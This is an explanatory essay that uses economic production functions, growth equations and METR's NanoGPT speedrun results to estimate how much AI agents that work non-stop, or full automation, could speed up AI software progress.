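When a cluster is full, then, the gain depends more on an agent's judgement than on how many hours it works. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes that AI cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. An agent that falls short of full automation could still usefully catch bugs and watch runs, but a company would want people to decide which large experiments get computer time.

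### What agents and people achieve for the same money

In July 2026 METR proposed comparing agents and people by cost instead of hours. Hours are a poor basis for comparison when an agent uses 32 GPUs and a person uses one. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as a person with the same budget. The agent's budget covers its experiments as well as the language model. Agents tend to find the easy gains cheaply and then stall, so the agent achieves more for the money below the horizon, and the person does above it.

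METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that cutting the time by another 1% takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to reduce the time further, starting from the March 2026 record.

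Two older models found nothing that held up when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gives them horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of what people would have to spend for the same result. If a person could achieve 1% for $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if a person needed $10,000, it would be $14,400.

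Working non-stop did not put the agents ahead. At a rate of 16 hours for each 1% of improvement, a person would achieve 2.5% in five 8-hour days, more than either agent managed in five days and nights. The agents also used far more computing power. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, or thousands of dollars for about 1% of improvement. By comparison, one of the contributors had spent about $3,000 on GPUs for 18 records. METR attributes some of this to its own set-up, which gave each agent constant access to 32 GPUs and probably encouraged wasteful experiments.

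The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because METR's estimate for people leaves out their computing costs and their background thinking, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over the year. But the contest's maintainer judged that only 50–60% of the agents' speed-up was worth adopting. Most of the agents' changes were small adjustments to settings, which are less likely to help with other models than the changes people tend to contribute.

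Models have improved since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The speedrun is a harder comparison because its contestants have already found most of the easy gains. If agents match people on the speedrun at every budget, there will no longer be an expenditure horizon, because no amount of money will buy more improvement from a person than from an agent.

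## How much faster progress becomes when labour triples

METR's comparison lets agents and people divide a budget between work and computing as they like. In the argument from sleep, the computing is fixed and only the labour grows. Economists estimate the effect of such a change with a production function, a formula that gives the output from a set of inputs. The best known is the Cobb-Douglas function, of which Redwood Research's formula is an example:

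pace of software progress = L^α × C^(1−α)

L is research labour and C is research compute, each measured as a multiple of its present amount, so the present pace of software progress is 1. The labour share, α, is the weight of labour. If α is 0.5, 1% more labour speeds up software progress by about 0.5%.

With three times the labour, the same compute and an α of 0.5, software progress is 3^0.5, or 1.73, times as fast. If software supplies half of overall progress, and growth in training compute continues to supply the other half at the same pace as before, overall progress is (1.73 + 1) / 2 = 1.37 times as fast. A company would make a year's progress in a little under nine months. This is the initial speed, before the easier improvements run out. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster, has done this kind of calculation in reverse, using observed progress to estimate the labour that would explain it.

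If agents waste half of their hours, labour rises only 1.5-fold, making software progress 1.22 times as fast and overall progress 1.11 times as fast. If agents triple a company's labour but take up a fifth of its research compute, C falls to 0.8 and software progress is 1.55 times as fast instead of 1.73.

The result also depends on α, which nobody has measured directly. If a company splits its research budget optimally between labour and compute, the Cobb-Douglas formula makes α equal to labour's share of the spending. OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which would put α at 0.41 and the gain from tripled labour at 1.57. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives compute a weight of about two thirds, which leaves one third for labour and implies a gain of 1.44.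 Redwood Research's range for α, from 0.3 to 0.7, gives gains from 1.39 to 2.16. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call how AI companies divide their research spending one of the biggest unknowns in the subject, and ask the companies to publish it.

### When labour cannot replace computing

The Cobb-Douglas formula has an implication that is hard to believe. With an α of 0.5, a company that lost 99% of its research chips could keep up its pace by using 100 times as much labour. A more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution or CES function, drops this assumption:

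pace of software progress = [α × L^ρ + (1−α) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can stand in for compute. When σ is near zero, extra labour is of little use without extra experiments. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is very large, the two inputs are interchangeable.

At equal weights and a σ of 0.5, the formula works like Amdahl's law. Tripling labour speeds up half of the work but not the other half, which is experiments, so software progress becomes 1.5 times as fast. Unlimited labour would only double the pace, because the experiments would still take as long as before. Every σ below 1 implies such a ceiling, which rises steeply as σ approaches 1.

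| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Pace with 3 times the labour | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.68 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.73 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 1.87 | 30 | No ceiling |
| Perfect substitution | 2.0 | 50.5 | No ceiling |

All the figures are for software progress, with compute held fixed and labour and compute weighted equally. Even if labour could substitute perfectly for compute, tripling it would only double the speed of progress, because labour was half of the total input and compute, the other half, has not grown.

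The choice of σ matters much less for sleepless agents, which triple labour, than for large numbers of copies. Raising σ from 0.5 to 2 increases the speedup from tripled labour only from 1.5 to 1.87 times, but it increases the speedup from a hundredfold rise in labour from about 2 to 30 times. For tripled labour, the weights matter at least as much as σ. With σ at 0.5, the speedup is 1.29 times if the labour share is one third and 1.8 times if it is two thirds.

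Most estimates of σ come from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a σ of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and a range across economic studies that corresponds to a σ between about 0.45 and 0.87. With equal weights, that range would put the ceiling on software progress somewhere between 2 and 100 times the present pace. Tripling labour would multiply that pace by 1.46 to 1.69.

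Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible, and concludes that σ in AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. It argues that a company with abundant labour could test ideas in smaller experiments, design each experiment better and optimise every layer of its software, whereas a washing-machine factory with too many workers has few such options. It also notes that economic studies usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust the studies' estimates for a company with a million agents, but a weak one for a company that has only tripled its labour, because tripling is not far outside the range they observed.

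Forethought also notes that estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, and this does affect the size of the first jump. Extra workers add little to a factory designed for fewer, but its owners can eventually rebuild it to use them. When agents first replace researchers, the experiment queue and the laboratory's habits would still suit people who go home at night, so the gain might be small. It would grow as the agents reorganised the work, which Forethought thinks could take days or weeks instead of years.

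There is also a historical argument against a low σ. The formula treats labour and compute alike, so at a σ of 0.5, unlimited compute would help a fixed staff no more than unlimited labour would help a fixed stock of chips. But the compute available for AI experiments has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude in about 13 years, while the number of people working on frontier AI research has grown by only three or four. With such a low σ, most of that compute would have been nearly worthless, which is hard to reconcile with how much companies paid for it. The usual reply is that experiments have grown too, so a company with a thousand times as many chips can run no more experiments than before if each one needs a thousand times as much compute.

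### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies can readily use computing in place of people, their compute per employee should have risen by more than the change in relative prices, and otherwise by less.

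In their baseline model, σ is 2.58. At that value, companies use six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute, so labour and compute are good substitutes. A second model replaces the amount of compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest training runs. Training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so each of these experiments became more expensive relative to an employee. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they could not use people instead. The second model's estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

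At equal weights, tripling labour would make software progress 1.9 times as fast under the baseline estimate, but would not speed it up under the other estimate.

Both estimates are uncertain. No company publishes its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of estimated training compute for every company in every year. The ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Using a fixed ratio especially weakens the second model, because it makes each company appear to run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second model's estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

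The baseline model relies on better data but fails a test of its own. If the amount of computing were the right measure, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. The baseline estimate also drops to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. That is low enough to imply a ceiling, although the gain from tripled labour would still be 1.70. In the second model, σ stayed near or below zero in every variation Whitfill and Wu tried.

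The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. One reason to think they do is that some methods help much more at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in one of 10^25. A researcher who tested it only in the small run could easily discard it.

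Forethought answers that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed down over the past ten years. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over that time. Software progress did not slow down, so researchers must have learned enough from smaller experiments.

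The second model allows for this answer. It includes a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, so a company that can learn from experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many. If that factor stays constant, it has no effect on σ. But if agents could learn as much as people do from experiments one third the size of those people need, the same chips would supply three times as many useful experiments. With labour tripled as well, software progress would be three times as fast whatever the value of σ. To get the full threefold gain on a fixed stock of chips, agents would therefore have to be better than people at learning from small experiments, as well as work longer hours.

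In practice, companies screen ideas in small runs and confirm the best in larger ones. Extra labour would speed up the screening more than the confirmation, which suggests a σ between the two estimates.

### Tasks that agents do not speed up

Slow tasks could also be a bottleneck, as well as computing. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models research as many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The overall pace is an average of the output on each task, in which the slowest tasks count the most. The paper's central example corresponds to a σ of 0.5.

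Jones, an economist, supports this value with earlier work on hundreds of scientific and technical fields, where the typical estimate was close to it. That work compared research teams with different members, so it is indirect evidence about machines. Jones also notes that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced nearly as much, because other parts of the work now take up the time.

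If machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress in Jones's model becomes 2.25 times as fast. If AI handles only half of those tasks, and the rest need equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, progress becomes 1.44 times as fast. These limits are higher than those from the simple formula, which fixes the stock of each input. Jones fixes the research budget instead, so when one kind of work becomes cheap, the laboratory spends the savings on the rest.

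Cheaper labour speeds up software progress more when an AI company can buy more chips. Suppose a company spends half its research budget on labour and half on computing, with a σ of 0.5, and agents do the same work for a third of the price. Software progress becomes 1.5 times as fast if the company cannot get more chips, and 1.61 times as fast if it can divide its budget again to suit the new prices. If labour became free, progress would be twice as fast without more chips and four times as fast with them.

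Jones finds that the range of tasks AI can do usually matters more than how well it does them. With infinitely productive machines, progress could be at most four times as fast if AI took over a quarter of the tasks people now do, and 225 times as fast if it took over 90%. Sleepless agents are only three times as productive, so their effect would be far below these limits, but the tasks left to people would still reduce it. In the same half-and-half company with a fixed stock of chips, suppose agents do 80% of the labour three times as fast, while people do the other 20% at their old pace. Software progress is then 1.36 times as fast, compared with 1.5 times if agents did everything. If all the researchers whom agents replaced moved to the remaining 20%, progress would be 1.53 times as fast, slightly more than under full replacement. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the researchers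 would get in each other's way and many would lack the right skills. But a company that kept its researchers and gave them the work agents do badly might still gain about as much as one that replaced them all.

Jones expects the largest gains in fields that are almost entirely thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and modest gains in fields that rely heavily on experiments, such as drug development. AI research involves both thinking and experiments.

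Some sceptics go further and argue that compute also limits research labour. In their view, researchers develop good judgement about which experiment to run almost entirely by seeing the results of similar experiments. Agents with three times the hours but the same number of experiments would gain no more of this experience each month than people did, and thinking harder about the next experiment would soon stop helping. The extra hours would go into coding and analysis. As a rough illustration, if judgement made up half of labour's weight in the Cobb-Douglas formula and did not grow, tripling the rest of labour would multiply the pace by 3^0.25, or 1.32, instead of 1.73.

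Agents have two ways around this. Training on the records of every experiment in the company could give them better judgement from the same number of runs. They can also write more efficient code, so that the same chips complete more runs. The objection is strongest for an agent that only matches a researcher, like the one in the argument from sleep, because an agent with no better judgement than a person has to test as many ideas for each success.

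### How much of AI progress comes from software

The last step is from software progress to overall progress. If software accounts for a share s of overall progress, and growth in training compute for the rest, then

overall progress multiplier = 1 + s × (software progress multiplier − 1)

If labour triples and α is 0.5, overall progress becomes 1 + 0.73s times as fast, where s is software's share of progress. That is 1.37 times as fast if software is half of progress and 1.49 times if it is two thirds, the share that Redwood Research uses.

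Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used public test results to estimate the share of AI progress that comes from software. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale and found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To separate software from compute, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models within each family use the same methods and data but different amounts of training compute, so the differences between them show how much capability extra compute adds. After subtracting this from the progress of the best models, they attributed about 0.30 units a year, or 54% of the total, to software. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

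The result depends heavily on which model family is used. Llama 3.1 seemed to benefit less from extra computing than the two older families, which leaves more of the progress to be explained by software. Across the three families, software could contribute between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, or from about a fifth to nine tenths of progress. Tripling labour would then speed up overall progress by a factor of between 1.13 and 1.67. This range is wider than the one from varying σ between 0.5 and 2, which is 1.25 to 1.43 when software accounts for half of progress.

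Software progress appears slower in experiments on small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, software efficiency rose about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew about 4.4-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues' figures imply, software's share of progress would be 30% at the first rate and 39% at the second. Both estimates probably understate software's share at the leading companies, because they cover small models and leave out the companies' secret methods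 and the later stage of training in which models learn to reason and use tools.

The production function may also be incomplete, because it leaves out data, which is important. Agents can filter and clean text all night, but they cannot make people write new material or record expert work any faster. If labour and compute each had a weight of 0.4, and new data from outside had the remaining 0.2, tripling labour would make software progress 1.55 times as fast.

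The boundary between software and computing is also not entirely clear. In another invented example from Davidson, a company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its 2026 model with three times as many. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. Tested at the size of the 2025 model, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. The extra gain depends on both the new methods and the larger run, so it could be counted as either software or computing. If it counts as software, software's share of the year's progress is 52%, and tripling labour speeds up overall progress 1.38 times. If it counts as computing, the share is 40% and the speed-up is 1.29. Davidson thinks the distortion is small in practice, because companies probably measure their software progress every few months, and training compute grows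 little in that time.

The most recent evidence from inside a company supports a high share for software. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan says that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders who overestimate a model's training compute will underestimate how much software contributed to its capabilities. If software were 80% of progress, tripling labour would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.59 instead of 1.37.

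Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with software having a large share of progress, because better software comes partly from experiments, which need chips. But a large software share raises the estimate, because faster software progress then does more for AI as a whole, while a large role for compute in research lowers it, because extra labour then does less for software. If software is 90% of progress but labour has a weight of only one third in producing it, tripled labour makes overall progress 1.40 times as fast, almost the same as when both figures are one half.

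## Why a single jump in research input fades

If labour and compute have equal weight, tripling labour makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast, but only at first. The extra research uses up the easier improvements sooner, and the ones that remain take more work to find. Progress then slows towards its old pace, although the company stays ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

### Why ideas get harder to find

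A company can discover an improvement only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up. One was deleting duplicate passages from web training text. The other was correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text, which gave better results for the same amount of computing. A company that has done both has to look for less obvious improvements.

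Other industries have much longer records of progress getting harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as a technology's rate of improvement divided by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also fell at more than 85% of the companies in the sample.

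Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity across the whole American economy fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s. Research effort rose 23-fold over that period, but productivity growth did not rise with it. New fields did open up, as semiconductors did after electric power, but they did not make up for the declining productivity of research in older ones.

One reason for the decline may apply less to AI. Inventors now file their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams, which suggests that people need more and more training to reach the frontier of a field. Copies of an agent don't need this training, but they still have to work in fields where the easy discoveries have already been made.

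### The growth equation

Economists describe this pattern with an equation from the theory of semi-endogenous growth. Charles Jones developed the theory. (He is not the Benjamin Jones who modelled research as a set of tasks.) In earlier theories, an economy with more researchers grew faster for ever. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of industrial economies contradicted this, and proposed a version that fitted the evidence. For AI software, the equation is

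growth rate of S = θ × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, R is total research input (labour and compute combined), and θ is a constant. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the effect of λ "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, doubling research input doubles the growth rate of software efficiency. If λ is smaller, some of the extra research duplicates work that others are doing at the same time. Ord calls the effect of β "fishing out", because the easiest improvements are found first. If β is 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves the growth rate that the same research input produces.

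The gain fades when β is above zero. If β were zero, software would never get harder to improve, and with a λ of 1, tripling research would permanently triple growth. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives β values of about 0.2 for computer chips, 3 for the American economy and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, assuming a λ of 1.

Now suppose that research input grows at a steady rate. Software can also grow at a steady rate, but only if the rise in R^λ exactly offsets the fall in S^(−β). This requires λ times the growth of R to equal β times the growth of S, so

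growth of S = r × growth of R, where r = λ/β

If software grows faster than the steady rate, improvements get harder more quickly than research expands, and growth slows back toward that rate. If software grows more slowly, the opposite happens and growth speeds up toward it.

The ratio r measures the returns to research. If λ is 1, Jones's figures imply an r of 5 for chips and one third for the economy. An r of 5 means that doubling cumulative research doubles chip density five times. Estimates for AI lie between these two values. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Tadepalli estimates an r of 1.07 for the efficiency of AI software, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

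### What the jump is worth

The steady growth rate of software depends on how fast research input grows, not on how large it is. Suppose R rises overnight by a factor m and then grows at its old rate, and better AI adds no further research labour. On the first day, software grows m^λ times as fast as before. Its growth returns to the old rate once improvements are m^λ times as hard to find, which happens when software efficiency is m^r times as high as it would otherwise have been. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect.

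To express the gain in years, divide the growth that the jump adds, r × ln(m), by the usual growth of software in a year, r × g, where g is the growth rate of R and ln is the natural logarithm:

lead in years = (r × ln(m)) / (r × g) = ln(m) / g

The lead in time, ln(m)/g, does not depend on the returns to research, r. A higher r means that the jump yields more software, but ordinary research also yields more. The lead equals the time R would have taken to grow by a factor of m without the jump. A threefold jump therefore puts the company ahead by the time it would otherwise have needed to triple its research input.

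Computer chips and the American economy are examples with very different values of r. Research on chips grew by about 7% a year. By this formula, tripling it overnight in the 1970s would eventually have made chips 3^5, or 243, times as dense as they would otherwise have been. That is almost eight doublings, or about 16 years of normal progress. Research effort in the whole economy grew by 4.3% a year. Tripling it would eventually have raised productivity by only 44%, but that equals about 26 years of normal growth. The economy would have gained more years because its research was growing more slowly.

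For AI, the lead in time is easier to estimate than the gain in software. A threefold jump in research input would eventually make software between 1.6 and 16 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, depending on where r falls in Tadepalli's interval. The lead would be the same at either end of that interval, as long as research input grew at the same rate.

### A threefold jump, year by year

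Suppose λ is 1, research input triples every year and software efficiency doubles every six months. Then r is about 1.26. The six-month figure comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and lies between two other estimates. The first, that the efficiency of training language models doubles every eight months, omits improvements made after the main training. The second, that the cost of running them halves about every four months, includes some savings from cheaper hardware.

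When λ is 1, software efficiency depends on the total research done so far, which Tadepalli shows by integrating the growth equation over time. If all the research before the jump counts as 1 unit, the total without the jump would be 3 units after one year and 9 after two. With the jump, the company does three times as much new research each year, so the totals would be 7 and 25.

After one year, the company is doing research at three times the rate it would have reached without the jump, but it has also accumulated 7/3, or 2.33, times as much research. Software progress is therefore 3/2.33, or 1.29, times as fast as it would have been without the jump. After two years, accumulated research is 25/9, or 2.78, times as large, and software progress is only 1.08 times as fast.

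| Time since the jump | Speed of software progress (usual pace = 1) | Doubling time of software | Lead in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.0 months | None |
| 3 months | 2.03 | 3.0 months | 4.3 months |
| 6 months | 1.63 | 3.7 months | 6.7 months |
| 1 year | 1.29 | 4.7 months | 9.3 months |
| 2 years | 1.08 | 5.6 months | 11.2 months |
| 3 years | 1.03 | 5.9 months | 11.7 months |
| Long run | 1.0 | 6.0 months | 12 months |

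In the long run, the company is one year ahead, which makes its software four times as efficient as it would otherwise have been on the same date. It gains more than half of this lead in the first six months.

Jones gives a formula for how long it takes to lose half of the extra speed:

half-life = ln((g₀ + g*) / g₀) / (β × g*)

Here g₀ is the growth rate just after the jump and g* is the steady rate. In this example the half-life is a little over three months. For an economy that starts at 2% growth and is heading back to 1%, Jones calculates a half-life of 14 years if β is 3 and 203 years if β is 0.2. The gain fades much faster in AI because research input is growing quickly. A company that triples its research every year soon does more new research than it did in its whole history before the jump, so the head start becomes a small part of the total.

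Agents that work non-stop triple the labour but not the other inputs to research. With a labour share of 0.5, total research input rises by a factor of 1.73 instead of 3. The doubling time of software therefore falls from 6 months to 3.5, but it is back up to 5.2 after a year. Software ends up half a year, or one doubling, ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If agents waste half of their hours, this lead is just over two months.

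These are leads in software progress. If software and computing contribute equally to overall progress, effective compute doubles every three months, so one extra doubling of software puts overall progress only three months ahead.

### When the lead is longer

Duplicated work reduces the peak speed but not the eventual lead. If λ is 0.5, tripling total research input makes software progress only 1.73 times as fast on the first day. After two years, progress is still 1.16 times as fast, compared with 1.08 times when λ is 1. The final lead is one year in both cases, because duplication also reduces what the company would have gained from its usual growth.

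That result assumes that duplication reduces the value of the extra research and of the usual growth in research equally. But hiring leads to more duplication than longer hours do, because new staff work in parallel. By one estimate, AI companies' computing has grown about fourfold a year, and their staff, adjusted for quality, has doubled each year. If computing and labour are weighted equally, research input would then grow about 2.8-fold a year, and tripling labour would be worth a little over six months of that growth.

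If the discount for parallel work cuts that doubling to a factor of 1.3, research input grows about 2.3-fold a year, and the lead rises to eight months. If labour were the only input, the lead would be more than four years, because hiring would take that long to match agents that work three times the hours. The actual lead is much shorter because computing grows so quickly.

Computing may not always grow this fast. If total research input grew only 1.5-fold a year, a threefold jump would be worth 2.7 years of progress instead of one. Software would still end up four times as efficient as without the jump, but that gain would normally take 2.7 years at the slower pace.

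Research input might also stop growing. Ord notes that a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth in this model. Each doubling of software takes longer than the last. A company with three times the research input would still reach every level of software in a third of the time, so nine years of progress would take three. Its lead would keep growing, as the formula implies when g is zero. But the gap between the two companies' growth rates on the same date would shrink, because the faster company would be working on harder problems.

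None of these cases makes software grow faster indefinitely. According to Davidson's *Speed-up calculator*, that would require research input to keep growing faster than before, or better AI to add to the research that improves it.

### Why there may be no visible jump

The table compares a company with no agents one day and a full set of them the next. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) predicts that automation will be more gradual, because agents will learn some research tasks sooner than others. Long tasks are slow to learn because each attempt takes a long time to produce a result. Training a leading model also takes about three months, which delays any improvement that needs a new model.

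If the same threefold gain in total research input arrives evenly over two years, research input grows 5.2-fold a year during the transition instead of threefold. The doubling time of software falls from 6 months to 4.4 after the first year and 4.1 after the second, but never gets close to 2 months. It starts to rise again once the transition ends. The lead still approaches one year, but without a sudden change in any month.

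Earlier agents will also have found many of the easier improvements before the last tasks are automated. One way to allow for this is to compare full automation with the AI of about eight months earlier instead of with purely human research. A forecaster who did this estimated about 2.5 years of AI progress in the first year after full automation, though that figure includes feedback from better AI. In the two-year example, agents would already provide a 2.1-fold gain eight months before the end, so the remaining step would be 1.44-fold, worth four months instead of a year.

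Agents that cannot do everything may run out of useful work sooner than the growth equation implies. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples faster than people but can reach only the lower branches, while people can reach the whole tree. When a new model comes out, a lab benefits from running agents until they have found most of the improvements they can, and then going back to people. Progress gets a one-time boost, after which people improve the software at the same percentage rate as before.

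Longer hours help only until agents have found the improvements within their reach. If agents working eight hours a day would find nearly all of these in 30 days, agents working non-stop would do so in 10. They would save 20 days but get stuck at the same point. Adding a second agent would not help much either, because it could find only the same improvements. Cunningham and Shetty estimate very loosely that, in March 2026, agents could improve well-studied code by as much as a professional would in between a week and a month. Newer models can find improvements that earlier ones could not.

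The public contest to train a small language model quickly offers some support for this. In October 2024, human contributors introduced a training method called Muon that cut the time by 21%. Two later improvements made with AI cut it by about 1% each. The comparison favours people because Muon came early, when there was more left to gain. But Muon was original research, whereas the changes made with AI used standard programming techniques, such as replacing slow loops with faster library code.

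In this model, each new generation of agents should produce a small jump followed by a slowdown. Cunningham and Shetty still expect total progress to look smooth, because companies release models and update the tools around them so often that one jump begins before the last has faded. People's discoveries also give agents new things to improve, and people use AI in their own work between the jumps.

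A series of one-time gains can therefore look like a permanently faster trend. Jones estimates that such gains account for more than 80% of the growth in American income per person since 1950. For example, average schooling rose by nearly a year per decade during the twentieth century, which added about half a percentage point to annual growth, but schooling has largely levelled off since the 1990s. Gradual automation could mislead forecasters in the same way, and much more quickly. In the two-year example, someone who measured a doubling time of about four months at the end of the transition might expect it to last, but a year later it would be 5.4 months and still rising.

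## When automation makes progress lastingly faster

A one-time gain fades because research input rises once and then grows at its old rate. Full automation would change that growth rate as well. Research labour would no longer be limited by how fast companies can hire, and would instead grow with the number of chips available to run agents. It would also grow as the software improves, because more efficient models let the same chips run more agents, and more capable models let each agent get more done.

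Chan and colleagues estimate how large such a workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and in an earlier test models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If a day's research takes that many tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It assumes that agents as good as top researchers would cost no more to run than today's models. OpenAI would also need some of its computing power to serve customers.

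Doubling the number of chips would double this workforce, and so would halving the computing each agent needs. Chan and colleagues expect an automated workforce to grow a hundredfold within months or years if efficiency keeps improving at its present pace. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

### The feedback factor

In the growth equation, software settles into growing r times as fast as research input. If labour has a weight of α in that input and compute has the rest, then

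growth of S = r × [α × growth of L + (1 − α) × growth of C]

S is software efficiency, L is research labour and C is compute. With human researchers, the growth of L comes from hiring. With agents, L is proportional to compute multiplied by software efficiency, as in Ord's version of the model, so the growth of L is the growth of C plus the growth of S. Software growth now appears on both sides of the equation, and solving for it gives

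growth of S = r × growth of C × 1 / (1 − α × r)

The last term is the feedback factor. Suppose a company makes its software 1% more efficient, and α × r is 0.5. The company gains 1% more labour, which eventually makes the software another 0.5% more efficient. That adds labour again, which produces another 0.25%, and so on. These gains add up to 2%, so the feedback factor is 2. It is 3 when α × r is two thirds and 10 when α × r is 0.9.

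If α × r is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the last, so the sum has no limit and progress keeps accelerating even if the company gets no more chips. If it is below 1, the loop multiplies the growth rate by a fixed amount, and software progress settles at a faster but steady pace for as long as compute keeps growing.

Forethought illustrates the threshold with a toy model in which labour is the only input, so α is 1. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two systems. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and a little over 1 month, and the model reaches infinite efficiency after 8 months. Improvements get harder to find in both cases,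 but progress accelerates only if the workforce, which doubles each time, grows faster than the number of papers needed.

### How large the boost could be

Suppose labour and compute currently grow at the same rate and α is 0.5. After automation, labour might grow twice as fast, even without better software, because extra compute can train smarter agents as well as run more of them. Research input would then grow 1.5 times as fast. If α × r is two thirds, the feedback factor of 3 makes software progress 4.5 times as fast as before. If software and compute each supply half of overall progress, and compute's pace is unchanged, overall progress is 2.75 times as fast. If α × r is 0.5 instead, software progress is 3 times as fast and overall progress is twice as fast.

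Forethought's speed-up calculator, which Davidson introduced in July 2026, lets users choose their own values for five inputs:

- g_L, the growth rate of human researchers today;
- g_C, the growth rate of compute, which stays the same after automation;
- γ, which converts the growth of compute into the growth of automated labour, so that labour grows at γ × g_C instead of g_L;
- α, the labour share;
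- r_cog, the strength of the feedback loop, which corresponds to α × r.

Davidson's quick best guesses make software progress 3.3 times as fast and overall progress 2.1 times as fast. Many combinations of inputs would give the same result. For example, suppose a company's staff, adjusted for quality, doubles each year and its compute quadruples. If α is 0.5 and γ is 1, automation makes research input grow 1.33 times as fast before any feedback. If r is 1.2, α × r is 0.6 and the feedback factor is 2.5. Multiplying 1.33 by 2.5 gives 3.3, so software efficiency would double every 2 months instead of every 6.7.

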